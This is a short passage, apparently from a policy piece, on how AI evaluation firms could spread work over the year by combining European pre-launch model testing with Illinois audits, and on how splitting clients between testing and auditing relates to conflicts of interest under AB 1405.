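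Regular audits could still help evaluators keep their specialists employed all year. European evaluations cluster around launches, but a developer and its auditor can schedule an Illinois audit for a quieter month. A firm could test models for some developers and audit others, which would avoid most conflicts of interest under AB 1405. It would need at least one client of each kind, and enough time between contracts for the specialists to do their own research.
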